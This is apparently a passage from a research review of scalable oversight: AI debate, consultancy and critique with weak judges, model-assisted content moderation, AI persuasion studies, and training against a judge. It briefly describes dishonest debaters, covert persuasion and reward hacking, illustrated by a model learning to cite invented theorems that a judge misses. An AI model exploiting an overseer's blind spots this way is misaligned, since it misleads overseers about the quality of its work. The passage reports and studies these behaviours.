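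The researchers used 620 graduate-level exam questions on which two leading models had disagreed and one was right. They tested two pairs of advisers: GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and the Chinese models GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were the much weaker GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. On average, judges were right 62.1% of the time after a collaborative discussion and 49.2% after a debate. They were right more often after collaboration in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, advisers and exam.

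Debate did strikingly poorly on these questions. Weak judges scored lower when the two advisers argued with each other than when they read each adviser's case separately, with no exchange between the advisers. Judges who read the separate cases scored 57.0%, and choosing between the two answers at random would have scored 50%.

The collaborative result provides little evidence about the judge, however, because the advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases and the judge accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. The better adviser in each pair would have scored 64.6% on average alone, slightly more than the collaborative procedure achieved. Discussion helped the Chinese pair, whose judges averaged 67.6% compared with 64.9% for the better adviser alone, but it hurt the other pair, whose judges averaged 56.5% compared with the 64.4% Claude would have scored alone.

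Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest, and they warn that two advisers can agree on a wrong answer. A judge who approves nearly every agreement offers no protection against this. Jiang and colleagues say a dishonest adviser would threaten debate just as much, but they didn't test this. In a debate, at least one side has to keep presenting the case against the other's answer, though this helps only if the judge can use that case. When the researchers used stronger judges, debate outperformed collaboration by about three to four points.

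### How debate changes as models improve

As models become more capable, debate will be useful only if judges keep up with debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by pairing models of many abilities. On questions about popular misconceptions, more capable judges were right more often, but more capable debaters were no better at making judges choose the wrong side, perhaps because the honest debater improves along with the dishonest one. The pattern was much the same on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth set neither the judge's ability nor the debaters' made much difference.

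They then estimated how well a chain of models could oversee a much stronger one. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger model, which then counts as trusted and supervises the next. The chain fails if any step fails. They set the gap between the first judge and the final model at 400 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess in which a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

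The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other oversight games, one of which was finding a backdoor hidden in code. The debate estimate is barely better than guessing because, as Engels and colleagues point out, a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, while random play almost never wins the other games.

Researchers also need errors that capable models can still miss. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) collects flawed reasoning in subjects such as medicine, mathematics and science, with errors that experts have checked. When it appeared, leading models already matched or beat conservative estimates of expert performance on most of its datasets, but it remains useful for testing weaker judges. *FindTheFlaws* also reports that it can be unclear exactly where an error is, even to someone who has both the right answer and the flawed one, so a critic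 may lose marks for objecting to a different step from the one the experts chose.

### Answers that stand until a critic refutes them

Answer keys will become scarce as models take on problems that people can't solve. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark that doesn't need one. An answer counts as correct until a critic makes a specific objection that survives checking, such as a counterexample to a step in a proof. The judge then only has to decide whether the counterexample works, rather than certify a fifty-page proof.

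In February 2026, researchers ran an experiment with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, in 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote and answered one question per area, which gave 352 questions. To stop models from posing impossible questions, the researchers admitted a question only if the answer from the model that wrote it survived criticism from all the other models. The other models then answered the question, and the model that wrote it tried to refute their answers. The two sides could debate each objection before the remaining models voted on it. If the vote wasn't unanimous, people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science decided, which took them about 90 hours in total.

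The resulting ranking of the models broadly matched their ranking on three mathematics competitions. It hardly changed when a weak model replaced the human experts in making the final decisions. Even GPT-3.5, by far the worst at answering the questions, agreed with the experts consistently enough to produce almost the same ranking. It may be better to have a weak judge rule on the objection itself, as Marro's judges had to. The gpt-oss judge that invented a rule for *n* = 0 had to rule on a whole program and could ignore the critic.

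An answer that has not been refuted can still be wrong. Marro and colleagues took pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question and had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, check whether they contradicted each other. It found a contradiction in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%), and at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. Two unrefuted answers could also agree and both be wrong. Contradictions were rare between the strongest models and much more common in pairs that included GPT-3.5, so the method may miss fewer errors as models improve.

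The method also works only when someone can demonstrate an error, for example with a test that a program fails. Marro and colleagues leave open whether their approach could work for ethical reasoning, creative writing or policy analysis, and caution against using it where a wrong answer has no flaw that can be demonstrated.

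## Experiments on harmful content and social bias

A critic can refute a proof with a counterexample but can't use one to prove that a comment is hateful. Moderators follow platforms' written rules about hate rather than just their own opinions, but applying those rules often requires judging what a comment implies, and careful readers disagree about that.

Suppose a platform bans hostility towards immigrants but allows criticism of immigration policy. Under a political party's video, someone writes, "Close the border while there's still a town left to save." One critic objects that the comment blames immigrants for ruining the town. Another replies that it calls for a border policy, which the rules allow. The first reading seems more likely if the video was about crimes by refugees, and the second if it was about a housing shortage, so a moderator who sees only the text has to guess. Experimenters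 can't insert an implied insult that every reader will recognise, the way they can insert a bug into a program and know it is there.

### Splitting the question in two

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, studied this distinction in comments on the TikTok accounts of German political parties. In a pilot, they asked annotators for a single verdict on each comment. Agreement was only 0.175, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then split the verdict into two questions, asking whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrays these groups negatively, for example by blaming them for social problems. Agreement was then between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar scale.

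Annotators agreed more about the first question than the second. Nearly everyone would say that the border comment refers to immigration policy, but they would disagree about whether it attacks immigrants. Splitting the question narrows the dispute, as debate is supposed to, but what remains is still hard to judge. Two annotators gave the same answer only 56–69% of the time on the most contested topics, compared with over 90% on clear-cut ones.

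The two questions also helped GPT-5.2. When it had to give a single verdict, it flagged 62% of the comments about welfare and economic competition. With two questions it flagged 34%, almost exactly the same share as people did. But on comments about border control, its rate was still 49 percentage points higher than people's, and an open model, Qwen3.5, did slightly worse. Hakimi and colleagues think the models react to border vocabulary combined with a negative tone, whatever the writer's position. Across all topics, people confirmed 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 flagged with two questions and 49% of those it flagged with a single verdict.

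Annotators' backgrounds affect their labels too. *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing* (2024) cites research in which male annotators relied more on slurs and offensive words when labeling than female annotators did. The men also agreed with each other more often, so majority votes tended to follow their labels.

One remedy is to ask the people the text is about, but they also disagree. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) had 110 disabled people look for prejudice in short stories about characters who shared their disability. In one story, a blind woman makes coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment". A third of the disabled participants in a later, separate group considered this ableist, for reasons such as excessive praise for an ordinary task. The original 110 all had experience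 or training in diversity or disability issues, yet agreement within their seven groups was low, from about 0.18 to 0.40.

### Five ways to combine a model with human raters

The largest of these experiments is Google's *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 40,000 comments that Google's raters had judged to be hate speech, harassment, violent extremism or election misinformation, and 10,000 that they had judged to break no rule. They gave each comment and the relevant policy to PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model. With the best prompts, the model agreed with the raters on about 90% of comments for harassment, 91% for hate speech and violent extremism, and 99% for election misinformation.

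Thomas and colleagues describe five ways to use such a model:

- **Pre-filtering:** the model removes comments that are clearly harmless, and people judge the rest.
- **Rapid escalation:** the model acts on clear violations without waiting for a person.
- **Autonomous rating:** the model decides every case.
- **Validation:** the model and a person both judge a comment, and if they disagree, more people look at it.
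- **Assistance:** the model shows the rater why a comment might break a rule, for example by highlighting words.

Only assistance closely resembles critique, because it gives the judge something to check. Validation partly resembles critique because it challenges a person's verdict, but it doesn't have to give a reason. The other three determine which comments people see and don't help anyone judge them.

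The 90% figure comes from tests with equal numbers of violating and harmless comments. In the live queue that Google used for its pilots, about 90% of users' reports were mistaken. If 1,000 reports included 100 violations and the model made errors at the same rates as it did on hate speech, it would correctly flag about 95 comments and wrongly flag about 114. The model is therefore better suited to clearing harmless comments than to deciding alone. In a 30-day trial that didn't affect real decisions, Thomas and colleagues estimated that pre-filtering could remove 41.5% of the queue while passing on 95.1% of the violations.

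In a separate pilot, the model assisted raters for two weeks by highlighting keywords in comments. The raters' recall was 9 percentage points higher than in the previous two weeks, and their precision was 11 points higher. The time they took didn't change significantly. Each period covered a little over 500 items.

This result is encouraging because real moderators became more accurate at their normal work. But the raters had volunteered for the feature, and nobody worked without it during the same two weeks, so practice or a change in the comments could explain part of the gain. The model also wrote no argument. In the fact-checking experiments of Jain and colleagues, also at Google, quotations from search results helped people while the model's reasoning did not. Like quotations, highlighted words may help because they direct the rater's attention without telling them what to conclude.

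### When the answer key is another person's verdict

In the Google study, "accuracy" means agreement with an earlier human verdict. To check those verdicts, the researchers judged 500 comments again. They thought that up to 2% of the comments in each violating category were harmless, and that 8% of the comments labelled harmless broke a rule. They couldn't decide about another 15% of those labelled harmless without more context. For example, "Shoot that dirtbag horse!" could be a threat or a remark about a video game.

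The researchers also reviewed 400 comments on which the model and the raters disagreed. They sided with the raters on 48% and with the model on 42%, and lacked the context to decide the rest. The model may therefore have been right in many of the cases counted as its errors. For example, it flagged a comment that consisted of "nice", a thumbs-up and the number 88, a neo-Nazi code that the human rater may have missed. But the researchers weren't trained raters and couldn't see the surrounding conversation as the original raters could, so their review doesn't provide a final answer key either.

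*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) argues that this is a general problem with using language models as judges. Researchers usually validate a model judge by showing that its scores correlate with human ones. The correlation is good evidence only if the human scores measure the right thing, but researchers often give annotators vague or inconsistent definitions. A judge that has learned to repeat the raters' mistakes will match their scores better than one that corrects them.

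### Audits of smaller and older models

Other researchers found much higher error rates than Google did, mostly in weaker models. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined twelve datasets of stereotypes, hateful posts and sentences about gender and jobs. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) audited three open models on tweets in June 2026. All three are small by current standards, each with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

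| Model | Task | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Hateful tweets | 60.4% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hateful tweets | 53.3% | 6.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | Hateful tweets | 23.9% | 31.6% |
| Zephyr-7B | Offensive tweets | 3.1% | 72.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with ten examples | Social bias | 55.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, with ten examples | Social bias | 18.6% | 35.9% |
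| DeBERTa-v2-XL, trained for the task | Social bias | 22.5% | 4.7% |

The errors don't all go in the same direction. Mistral flagged most of the harmless tweets in the hate-speech test, while Zephyr missed nearly three-quarters of the offensive tweets. Zephyr correctly estimated that 43.0% of the 500 tweets in the hate-speech test were hateful, but only because it missed about 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 others. A researcher who checked only the total would have thought the model was highly accurate.

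The F1 score can also hide such errors. About 70% of the texts collected by Majumdar and colleagues were biased, so a model that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.82 on biased texts. Without examples to learn from, the four general-purpose models scored between 0.82 and 0.84, even though the largest has 72 billion parameters. They flagged between 53% and 77% of the unbiased texts. In one text labelled unbiased in the datasets, the writer complains that "they think every black person is a criminal". The writer repeats the stereotype to object to it, so a model that reacts only to the words will wrongly flag the text.

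DeBERTa, a much smaller model, did better after training on part of the same collection. Some of its advantage probably comes from learning how those datasets were labelled, so it might do worse on texts labelled by other people.

*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 comments in Bangla, a language with less training data, using five categories of harmful content and one for harmless comments. The researchers also told the models to answer as different kinds of people. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers differed in 31% of cases depending on whether it was told to answer as a journalist. No model met the researchers' standard for a human-like annotator. The newest models tested, including o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from 2024 and early 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the best models at the end of 2026.

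Newer models probably make fewer clear mistakes, but ambiguous cases remain difficult. In *RedVox* (2026), GPT-5.5 sorted speech models' responses into safe, unsafe and "controversial", a category for content that is acceptable only in some settings. It distinguished safe from unsafe responses well, and 92.2% of its errors involved the controversial category. Because that category depends on the setting, it is hard to say how many of these errors are reasonable disagreements.

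### Choosing which comments people should see

Disagreement between models can identify ambiguous comments for people to review, but it misses errors the models share. In *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), three copies of GPT-4o judged 171 Korean comments and disagreed on 28 of them. On those 28, human moderators who weren't native speakers were right 75% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. The three copies agreed on the other 143 comments, which no person would have reviewed, but were wrong on 31 of them.

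Hakimi and colleagues found a related problem when they trained small classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2–14% of their errors with more than 90% confidence, compared with 11–30% for classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels. A platform that sends only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would therefore miss a larger share of the errors if it used classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels.

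### What happens when people read the model's reasons

Nearly all of this evidence is about classification, in which a model gives its own verdict. Few studies appear to test directly whether a model can do what a critic must, which is to improve someone else's verdict on harmful content.

In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in December 2022, a model criticises its own response according to a written principle and then revises it. The revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. But large models did about as well when asked to revise without writing a critique first, and the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In 2023, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues reported in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that large enough models gave less biased answers when simply told to avoid bias. Both results concern a model's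 own behaviour, not whether a critique helps a person recognise harm.

Debates between models can also take place without a separate judge to decide between the arguments. In the hate-speech prompts of *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026), each of two models reads the other's reasoning, criticises it and then updates its own answer. This may produce better labels.

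*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) favours a role for models that is closer to critique, in which they handle the easy cases quickly and give human moderators reasons to consider in the hard ones. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) tested how such reasons affect people's judgements in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*. They chose 100 tweets, half of which the original annotators had disagreed about. GPT-3 then explained why each tweet was hateful, why it wasn't, or both. Different groups, totalling 2,400 people, rated how hateful the tweets were from 1 to 5.

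| Explanation shown | Average rating of tweets labelled non-hateful | Average rating of tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why the tweet is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both, side by side | 3.14 | 3.97 |

A one-sided explanation could push people towards whichever verdict it defended, which is also a danger in consultancy. For example, one tweet said to ban the Nazis before worrying about the writer's tweets. When asked to explain why the tweet was hateful, GPT-3 wrote that it "downplays the severity of Nazi ideology".

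Wang and colleagues also report that the explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets, but this figure is hard to interpret. They counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority verdict of three people who read an explanation differed from that of three others who hadn't. Some verdicts would have differed anyway. If 70% of people consider a tweet hateful, two panels of three will disagree 34% of the time even if neither reads an explanation. The experiment had no second panel without explanations to measure how often this happened. The changes in average ratings are better evidence, because many were statistically significant and followed the direction of the explanation.

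Showing people both explanations, much like a debate without rebuttals, barely changed their average ratings. This protects people from one-sided persuasion, but it isn't evidence that they judged the tweets any better. People may also skip part of a longer text. The step-by-step version of the paired explanations averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who rated tweets with it never scrolled to the end.

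Good writing is a poor guide to whether an explanation is right. Hasan and colleagues found that models could produce reasons that closely resembled human ones even when the models' labels were wrong, although the study's automatic similarity scores tend to be high for almost any relevant text. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), human evaluators found explanations that defended a wrong label acceptably fluent but gave them lower marks for content, so people can sometimes notice poor reasons. The evaluators also reported that some explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was.

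Smith and colleagues came closer to testing a critic. They had GPT-4o mark the ableist phrases in their stories, explain the problem and suggest a correction. They then assembled a second critique of each story from their first group's comments. More than 100 other disabled people read both critiques, believing that AI had written both. These readers agreed with the two about equally often, roughly 72% of the time on average, but 44% preferred GPT-4o's critique and 23% preferred the human one.

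The experiment can't show which critique was more accurate, because there was no answer key and participants rated only the sentences that a critique had flagged. GPT-4o wrote cautiously, with phrases such as "may reinforce stereotypes", and put its overall analysis in bullet points, while the human critiques were blunter and more political. Since participants agreed with both about equally often, their preference for GPT-4o's critiques probably reflects its clarity and tone. A developer who trained a critic on such preferences could end up rewarding its style.

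## Experiments on contested facts and on questions without an agreed answer

People often judge new arguments about vaccines or welfare by beliefs they have held for years, whereas two moderators who disagree about a comment can consult the same policy. Researchers can still check verdicts against an answer key when the question is a contested fact, such as whether cloth masks filter the air less well than surgical ones. On a question without an agreed answer, such as whether the state should pay everyone a basic income, they can directly observe only which side people take and whether they change it.

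### COVID-19 claims before believers and sceptics

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. For example, one claim is that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients, and another is that infected people without symptoms may carry as much virus as people with them. The team surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

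Each judge gave a verdict on a claim with a confidence rating, read three rounds of argument while asking questions, and gave a final verdict. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant. The team collected 448 debates and 448 consultancies, each lasting about 11 minutes.

| Judges | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
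| All | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Mainstream | 63.4% | 55.9% | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% | 64.3% | 62.0% | 69.0% |

Judges were right ten points more often after a debate than after a consultancy. The lead was 15.2 points among mainstream judges, who already trust the science, and 4.7 points among sceptics, where it was not statistically significant. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, but a lone consultant made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. Even that difference may be chance, because a test of whether the two groups responded differently to the two formats found no clear effect.

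Debate did better than consultancy because judges gave up about half as many right answers, not because they corrected more mistakes. In the consultancies, judges changed their verdict 164 times, 79 times to the right answer and 85 times to the wrong one. In the debates, they changed it 117 times, 74 times to the right answer and 43 times to the wrong one. Consultants faced no opponent, and when one argued for the wrong answer to a mainstream judge who had started out right, the judge gave in about 60% of the time.

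Debate also made judges' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence in a verdict and the result (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower scores are better. A judge who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the average score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, which is worse than judges would have scored by always saying 50%. Judges were still overconfident after both.

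### What else could explain the difference

Consultancy did poorly partly because, as in other comparisons of this kind, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when the consultant argued for a falsehood. If judges kept responding this way, a consultant who was right about 70% of the time would do as well as debate, and one who was right 90% of the time would bring judges to 79% accuracy.

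People who ask an ordinary chatbot about COVID-19 also consult a single adviser, but it hasn't been assigned a side to argue. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), people in the UK who researched topics such as COVID-19 and climate change learned about as much with a chatbot as with a search engine. Debate should therefore have to outperform web search too, but Rahman and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

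The judges also differed between the two conditions. All 68 took part in the consultancies, which came first. The team then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 had also had practice by then. They started only about two points ahead, so they probably didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. This selection could explain some of debate's ten-point lead.

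Both debaters argued from sources that the researchers had found on the web, including misinformation for the debater who had to defend a falsehood. Judges saw the citations but couldn't open them. The researchers found reliable sources easily but often needed a targeted search to find misinformation, so the honest side probably had better material. That advantage is realistic for a subject that scientists have studied intensively, but less so for a new rumour, when good evidence may not exist yet.

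It is also unclear how many of the claims concerned strongly held beliefs. One was that flight has allowed bats to evolve defences against viruses, which few people would feel strongly about. Before hearing any arguments, sceptics were right about 61% of the time and mainstream judges about 64%. The gap would probably have been wider if most of the claims had been about the beliefs that divided the groups. The experiment shows that debate can help people with strong views on the pandemic to judge specific facts, which is probably easier than changing those views.

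### Model judges with borrowed beliefs

Rahman and colleagues then used GPT-4o as the judge and told it to answer as one of the human participants, with that person's age, politics, religion and beliefs about COVID-19. These persona judges were right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Human judges were right after 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona after 69.8%.

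In consultancies, the personas raised the share of GPT-4o's verdicts that matched the human judge's from 52.2% to 64.7%. In debates, they made GPT-4o more accurate but did not make its verdicts match the human judge's more often. The match rate was 66.1% with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges who are right 78% and 70% of the time would agree on about 61% of claims even if their errors were unrelated. Persona judges are therefore a poor guide to how sceptical people respond to debate. They are also a weak test of scalable oversight, because the same model argued both sides and judged the result.

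The team extended the work to 184 claims about climate change, using only model judges. Advisers who argued for the wrong answer again made the judges much less accurate. Debate gave steadier results, although GPT-4o's verdicts depended partly on whether the correct debater spoke first. About 80% of the claims were true, so a judge that called every claim true would have been right about that often. Without human judges, the experiment can't show whether debate helps people who hold strong beliefs about the climate.

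### Models that take sides

A judge assessing a COVID-19 claim should decide whether it is true or false, but a judge who declares a winner on a question with no agreed answer may be claiming more than the arguments can support.

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 two-sided questions from ten datasets to test whether models recognise that a question has no agreed answer. The questions cover disagreements about moral dilemmas, the causes of events, ambiguous language, unsolved scientific problems, personal taste, public controversies and social customs. Examples include whether biting your nails in public is rude and whether parallel universes exist. When a dataset recorded human answers, the researchers generally kept questions on which no more than 70% of people had chosen the same side.

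The researchers tested five models in three roles. When answering, a model could take a side or call the question debatable. When judging, it read a short case for each side and either compared the two or scored each from 0 to 10. In the debates, two copies of a model argued for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie. They counted a model as neutral when it called a question debatable, declared a tie or gave both sides the same score. The table shows how often each model was neutral, averaged over the ten datasets.

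| Model | Answering | Scoring each side separately | Comparing two short cases | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 61% | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 33% | 11% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 38% | 0.3% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 29% | 0.4% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 33% | 13% | 38% |

All five models were neutral on most questions when they answered directly, but picked a side on most when they judged a debate between two opposing cases. On 100 public controversies, GPT-4o called 94% of the questions debatable but declared a tie in only 28% of the debates. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 90% and 11%. In moral dilemmas, the judges often favoured saving more lives. When scientific results were mixed, as on whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections, they tended to answer no.

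Radharapu and colleagues conclude that debate doesn't preserve neutrality, and models were indeed less neutral when judging debates than when answering questions. But judging a debate also involves comparing two cases, and all five models declared more ties after debates than when they compared two short cases without one. The two set-ups used different instructions, so debate itself may not explain the increase. Still, there is no sign in these figures that debate makes model judges more partisan.

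They also report that debate judges tend to keep their initial stance, whichever model is debating. When each model judged debates between copies of the other models, it declared ties about as often as before. This suggests that a judge's readiness to take sides depends more on the judge than on the debaters. It is weaker evidence that the judge keeps to a particular side, because a judge could declare ties in 30% of debates every time and still switch sides in the rest.

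A model can give a neutral verdict without detecting that a question is controversial. When GPT-4o scored one-word answers such as "yes" and "no" separately, it gave both answers the same score on 95% of the public controversies, because it gave nearly all answers the lowest score. Neutrality also depends on the wording of the prompt. On questions with conflicting evidence online, GPT-4o was neutral 85% of the time when the prompt offered a neutral option and 31% when it didn't.

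Neutrality can also be the wrong answer. A judge that declared a tie on whether the measles vaccine causes autism would be mistaken. One question in the collection is whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, and Radharapu and colleagues accept that people may disagree about whether it belongs there. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, so their percentages are weak evidence about current models, but developers can run the same comparison between roles on newer ones.

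### What could replace accuracy

An answer key for questions about assisted dying would need one correct conclusion, and whoever wrote it would be scoring judges against the writer's own values. Using the majority opinion doesn't solve this, because majorities can differ between countries or decades without anyone having made a mistake.

Researchers could instead measure how well a debate covers the arguments. On assisted dying, for example, informed people on each side could list the arguments they find most important, such as relief from suffering or pressure on disabled people. After the debate, the researchers would check how many of these the judge could explain, and ask each side whether the judge had described its case fairly. If the lists contained 12 arguments, and judges could explain nine after a debate but only five after a consultancy, the debate would have informed them better,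 regardless of how they voted.

People may dispute the lists too, but those who disagree about the law can often agree on what the main arguments are. A debate full of false claims could still score well on coverage, so someone would also have to check the facts. The measure resembles Overton pluralism, the aim of having a model present a range of reasonable views. Radharapu and colleagues think models come closest to this aim when they answer a question directly, which is a reason to compare debate with a plain, balanced answer.

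Another possible measure is how closely a model's verdicts match the spread of human views. Radharapu and colleagues compared model judges with human votes on moral dilemmas, causes and ambiguous language. The more consistently a judge took one side, the further its verdicts were from the split in the human votes.

Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained models to match their confidence to the level of agreement among human annotators. Suppose three of five annotators call a post offensive. A model that calls it offensive with 90% confidence has chosen the majority label, but its confidence is 30 points higher than the share of annotators who chose that label. At 65% confidence, the gap would be five points. The team found that training on majority labels alone tended to make models overconfident on posts that annotators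 disagreed about.

They then rewarded models for matching the human split and for explaining why readers might disagree. A small Llama model trained this way had an average gap of 17 points on offensive posts and 13 on sarcastic replies, compared with 24 and 31 when trained on majority labels. Its accuracy on the majority label was also slightly higher.

With only three to six annotators per text, however, the split among them is a rough estimate of how the public divides. If the public is evenly divided on a post and five people label it, there is a 37.5% chance that at least four of them will agree. The model then learns to treat the post as a fairly clear case. Even a model that matched the public split perfectly would only predict the percentage on each side, and someone deciding how to vote on assisted dying needs to know why people disagree.

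### Persuasion as a rival explanation

When someone changes sides after a debate about basic income, it is hard to tell whether they learned something or gave in to a persuasive text, because there is no agreed answer to check their new view against.

The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) give reasons to take persuasion seriously. In nearly 19,000 text conversations, most of them about ten British policy proposals, an AI or a person usually tried to persuade the other party. Elite competitive debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI raised it by 4.6 points more, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to research them.

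The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

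When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Rahman and colleagues collected verdicts straight after the arguments, so their results don't show whether debate's benefits last.

AI may have much less influence outside a conversation meant to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a specially built chatbot. For one group, it spent eight weeks arguing against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the topic could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary version for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the single conversation by 0.36. Support for a basic income of $1,500 a month moved by about 1 percentage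 point with the covert arguments, compared with 21 with the single conversation.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade, since it raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations and 40% of its users never saw the subject mentioned. Those who did see it still changed their views far less than people in the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument.

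A debate is much more like the open conversation, since the judge has agreed to read long arguments about one question. The one-point result should therefore give little reassurance to people who design debates. Judges know that the debaters are trying to win, but this may not protect them from being swayed. People rated the openly persuasive chatbot as much more biased than one that discussed autumn, and it still changed their views.

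### Whether opposing advocates cancel each other out

Each of these conversations had one persuader, and supporters of debate can argue that an opponent would cancel much of the effect. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, two debaters who make the same number should roughly cancel each other out. There is some evidence for this. When Wang and colleagues showed people GPT-3's reasons for and against calling a tweet hateful, the average ratings barely moved. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI could talk people into conspiracy theories but that later corrections reversed the effect.

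On contested facts, the COVID-19 debates appear to have favoured the truth. Most judges started out right, so if the 117 changes of verdict had been unrelated to the truth, about 74 would have been to the wrong answer and 43 to the right one. The actual numbers were the other way round. Better sources on the true side may have contributed to this as much as the rebuttals did.

When a question has no agreed answer, it is harder to interpret a debate that leaves judges' average view unchanged. The two debaters may have been equally persuasive, or the judges may have ignored the debate. A measure such as coverage could distinguish people who understood both cases from people who read neither.

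Balance also requires the model to argue equally well for both sides. When Radharapu and colleagues had models score opposing cases separately, the scores differed by only about 1.1 points out of 10 on average. But in the study by Velez and colleagues, users whose chatbot was assigned to favour basic income had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, and the chatbot usually argued directly. Users whose chatbot was assigned to oppose it had an average of 1.8, and the chatbot often began by conceding the policy's benefits.

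In the open conversations, the imbalance went the other way. Arguing against a basic income moved its supporters by 0.42 standard deviations, while arguing for it moved its opponents by 0.22. The two audiences started with different views, so these figures don't show which case was stronger. But they suggest that two copies of the same model arguing opposite sides may not offset each other's effects on opinion.

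A developer's safeguards can also favour one side of a debate. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, and that telling a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at spreading them. On a contested fact, these safeguards favour the truth. On assisted dying, a model that argued fluently for one law and reluctantly for the other would make the debate more like a consultancy, and the judge might not notice.

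Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has access to the same models. One way to check for such a bias before a debate would be to show each side's case alone to separate groups from the same population and compare how much each group's views change.

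## Training experiments: what happens when models learn to satisfy a critic or judge

In most of the experiments so far, the model that wrote the answer was not trained on the judge's verdict. When verdicts are used as training rewards, the judge's earlier verdicts shape the model's later answers, so a judge who was reliable at the start may not stay reliable.

Suppose a judge catches 90 of every 100 wrong answers, and the ten it misses all cite a theorem that doesn't exist. Those ten earn a reward and the other 90 earn nothing, so training makes invented theorems more common. If every wrong answer eventually cites one, the judge will catch none of them, even though the judge hasn't changed. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model's score goes up without the model getting better at the task. An error rate measured on a fixed set of answers, as in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues,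 can't rule out reward hacking.

### Training on human approval

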